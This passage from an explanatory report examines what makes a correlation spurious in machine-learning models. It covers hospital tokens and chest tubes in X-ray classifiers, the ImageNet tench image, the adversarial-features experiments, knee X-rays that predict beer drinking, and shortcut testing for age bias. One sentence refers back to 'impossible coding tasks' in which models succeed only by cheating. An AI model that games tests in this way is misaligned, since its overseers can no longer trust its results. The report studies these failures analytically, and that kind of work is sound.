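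The token is spurious by every criterion, so a researcher can call it spurious without choosing between them. The choice matters if we ask about the hospital instead. A doctor who knew that a third of the scans at one hospital showed pneumonia would reasonably be quicker to suspect it there, so using the hospital is more human-like than using the token.

### Cues that generalise and still cause trouble

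Zech and colleagues mention a cue that is spurious by some criteria but not others. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. This rule might work at hospitals around the world, since the treatment is common. But it would fail on patients who arrive at an emergency department with a pneumothorax and no tube.

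The rule based on the tube probably generalises to scans from another hospital's wards, but it doesn't generalise to untreated patients. For a tool meant to find untreated cases, the rule is misleading, even if it passes a test at ten new hospitals.

Bell and Wang argue that papers rarely specify the data to which a correlation should generalise. They point out that no rule can work on every possible distribution, because some distributions will always break the correlation it uses. If a correlation had to generalise to all of them, every correlation would be spurious.

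Average scores can also hide a failure to generalise. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports MIT research in which the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. A correlation might therefore generalise to patients overall but not to a large group of them.

Other correlations generalise well but are harmful. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with abuse, and probably will continue to. But a model that uses this correlation will also flag harmless posts containing words like "gay" or "lesbian". Someone who cares about the people whose posts are removed would call the correlation spurious, even though someone who cares only about average accuracy might keep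 it.

The causal definition conflicts with generalisation too. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and moonlight don't cause each other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides reasonably well from moonlight.

### The man holding the fish

Relevance, one of the four criteria, depends on how the task is set up. Bell and Wang reproduce an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet gives each image a single label from a list of classes that includes "tench", "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person". So "tench" is the only correct label, and only the pixels showing the fish count as relevant.

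The photographer would probably have described the picture as a person proud of a catch, and a system that writes captions would have to recognise the person as well as the fish. On this view, the angler is irrelevant only because of ImageNet's list of labels.

That argument is right about the photograph but goes a little too far when applied to the class "tench". If ImageNet added the label "angler", the person would become relevant to that label but would still not be part of a tench. Crowdworkers asked to separate core from spurious features could still call the angler's hands spurious for "tench". The list of labels determines which classes the model has to recognize, but some features belong more clearly to a given class than others.

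*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* turns relevance into a formal definition. A task maps input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, to target features, $F_{\text{target}}$. Some of the input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation between an input feature $f_i$ and a target feature $f_j$ is spurious if

$$f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \setminus F_{\text{relevant}} \quad \text{and} \quad f_j \in F_{\text{target}}$$

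A correlation can be called spurious when an input feature predicts the target but isn't one of the relevant features. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation.

This definition doesn't mention generalisation, harm, people or causes. Under it, a model that recognises a pneumothorax by its chest tube is taking a shortcut even on a ward where the tube always gives the right answer. Under the definition from Geirhos and colleagues, which the rest of this report uses, the model takes a shortcut only if its rule fails somewhere the intended solution would succeed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also rejects an earlier definition, by Ye and colleagues, that reserves "spurious" for features that don't predict the target. A spurious correlation can be perfect, as the one between position and shape was in the pictures of stars and moons.

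The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. World-induced ones exist outside the dataset, like the tendency of waterbirds to be near water. Sampling-induced ones come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A more representative sample would remove the signature's correlation with the label, but the water would still correlate with it.

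The correlation between hospital and pneumonia seems to have two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and these patients may have had more pneumonia. Zech and colleagues' labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted a scan as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference comes from the labels.

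The formal definition makes the role of intention clear, but someone still has to decide what goes into $F_{\text{relevant}}$. In medicine, that can be difficult even for experts. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a chest X-ray. When the researchers added these signs to scans with no findings, existing models often became more confident about other diseases too. This might be a shortcut, but some chest diseases occur together, and a doctor who saw one might also look harder for another.

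Even when the relevant region is clear, a shortcut can be hard to detect. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested image models after hiding parts of medical images. For chest X-rays, it found strong evidence that the models used regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. For glaucoma, an eye disease, accuracy alone showed no sign of a shortcut. As with the ImageNet heatmaps, the models could still have relied on a spurious cue within the relevant region.

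### Patterns that people can't see

Human-likeness and generalisation conflict most sharply in research on adversarial examples. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a network's answer from "dog" to "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change adds a pattern that people can't see but that does predict "cat" in ordinary photographs. Another explanation is that networks have flaws with no connection to real dogs and cats.

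They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

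$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. For example, suppose one feature measures the shape of the ears and another a faint texture. Their correlations with the label are 0.4 and 0.5. If the adversary can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the texture feature by 0.8, their worst-case values are 0.3 and −0.3. Both features are useful, but only the ears are robustly useful. The texture is the better predictor on unaltered photographs, so a network trained for accuracy has good reason to use it.

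"Useful" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report. It requires only a correlation with the label in a particular set of data, so the hospital token would qualify. The token might also count as robustly useful, since an adversary limited to tiny changes couldn't erase a piece of metal. Robustness to small changes is therefore a poor test for spurious cues. Small changes also disrupt a large background less than a fine detail of the object, which may help explain why the adversarially trained networks in the ImageNet studies relied more on spurious features.

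Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and went through these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each photograph, and alter the photograph very slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the photograph with the new class. A picture that people still see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
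4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network got 63.3% of the test photographs right. A network trained on the original data got 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

In another version, the new class always depended on the old one, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. This is a harder test because the visible features now consistently suggest the wrong answer. A network that learned "things that look like dogs are cats" would get every dog in the test wrong. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something else from the altered images.

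Ilyas and colleagues attribute this result to real patterns in the alterations. The first network had learned faint patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, and the alteration added those patterns to the photograph of a dog. The second network learned to connect the patterns with the label "cat". What it learned carried over to the test because unaltered photographs of cats contain the same patterns. Training does not favour patterns that people can see, so a network will use any pattern that helps it predict the label.

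These patterns are spurious by the human-likeness criterion. They generalise to ordinary new data but fail if the data include adversarial changes. Their relevance is unclear, because a faint texture might be part of a cat's fur or a by-product of how people photograph cats.

### Whether the patterns are bugs after all

Later in 2019, in a discussion of the paper in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran replied that adversarial examples can also be "just bugs". He designed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the new network did no better than chance on ordinary photographs. At least some adversarial examples therefore contain no pattern that generalises.

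Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but not the criticism. They had claimed that useful patterns can cause adversarial examples, which doesn't rule out other causes. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples failed to fool other networks. This fits their account, because an alteration that exploits a real pattern in the data should also fool other networks, which should have learned the same pattern. Their reply seems right, but it means their paper's title is too general.

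Gabriel Goh raised a narrower problem in the same discussion. He found that some of the accuracy in the random version came from robust features, which the alterations had also shifted slightly towards the new class. He found no such effect in the version where the new class depended on the old one, so that version's 43.7% is better evidence than the random version's 63.3%.

### Beer, beans and knees

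Medical images also contain patterns that people can't see. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks had an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. These scores are modest but well above guessing, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying the results weren't due to "mere chance".

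The study resembles the impossible coding tasks, where any success had to come from cheating. A knee X-ray doesn't show what the patient eats, so the networks must have used something else. Dartmouth Health's own account, *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer*, suggests that they used differences in equipment and clinical site, and reports that attempts to remove such influences were only marginally successful. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same collection of X-rays, found that a network could identify the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between centres, so the centre could help to predict almost anything that varied with them.

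*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) argues that the predictions should have been impossible for a network with any real understanding, but a person who recognised the clinic and knew the local diet could also guess better than chance without misunderstanding knees. The mistake would be to conclude from such guesses that beer changes the knee.

Whether the cue is a problem therefore depends on what the prediction is for. In Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research*, the senior researcher, Peter Schilling, contrasts medical research with detecting credit card fraud. If a model flags a suspicious payment, he asks, "who cares why it thinks that?" A bank could reasonably call the cue useful as long as it kept working, but a researcher looking for the causes of a disease would call the same kind of cue misleading.

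Some of the information about beer may also have come from the patients. Men drink more beer than women on average, and networks can often predict a patient's sex from a medical image. If the network used sex, the correlation is harder to call spurious than one involving a scanner or a metal token, because sex has a real connection to beer drinking.

### Age as evidence and as a shortcut

Many diseases become more common with age, so a doctor reading an X-ray will take the patient's age into account. A model that does the same may be using good evidence, or it may give age too much weight and overlook clear signs of disease in a young patient. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) try to distinguish these two cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

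One definition of shortcut learning is an effect of a sensitive attribute, such as age or race, that doesn't considerably improve performance but does affect fairness. It doesn't require the attribute to be non-causal or irrelevant, because age may be partly causal. The definition combines the harm criterion with a test of usefulness, and it leaves the user to decide how much improvement is "considerable".

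Brown and colleagues measured unfairness across ages by how much a model's error rates change as patients get older. The error rates of their ordinary chest X-ray models changed by about 11% to 22% per decade of life. The models also contained information about age, although nobody had trained them to predict it. But a model can represent age without using it, as the probing experiments showed for tense, so the researchers intervened on the models.

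The researchers gave each model the task of predicting age alongside the diagnosis. By changing the strength and direction of the training signal from this task, they could make the model keep more information about age or discard it. They trained 125 models for each dataset, using 25 settings with five random seeds each. For every model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could read age from its internal representation, and how unfair its diagnoses were. If models with less information about age are consistently fairer, the unfairness probably comes from using age as a shortcut.

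The table shows the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness of the diagnoses. A negative value means that models with less information about age were fairer. An effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| Diagnosis and training data | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion, age gap between classes widened | −0.668 | < 0.001 | Yes |
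| Effusion, ages balanced between classes | 0.116 | 0.218 | No |
| Acne, original data | −0.177 | 0.075 | No |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew in advance which dataset should encourage a shortcut. They also confirm that how well age can be read from a model is a poor guide to its fairness. Among models from which age could be read about equally well, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the data with the wider age gap.

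The results on the two original datasets are harder to interpret. The method labels effusion a shortcut but not acne, although the difference between their correlations (−0.224 and −0.177) could easily be chance. The labels differ because effusion's p-value is just below 0.05 and acne's is just above it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests only whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how strong it is.

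The label for using age to detect effusion also depends on what the user wants. Models with less information about age were slightly fairer but less accurate overall. A hospital that put accuracy first might decide that age improved performance enough to count as evidence, while one that put equal treatment first might call the same use a shortcut.

The hospital's choice was easier for race. Brown and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart from chest X-rays and found that the models with more information about race were less fair. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original.

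In the acne models, error rates differed by up to 53% per decade, and the models missed more cases in older patients. Reducing the information about age didn't reliably help. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as too few examples from some groups, conditions that look different in different patients, and poor labels. If one of these is the cause, making the model ignore age wouldn't help older patients.
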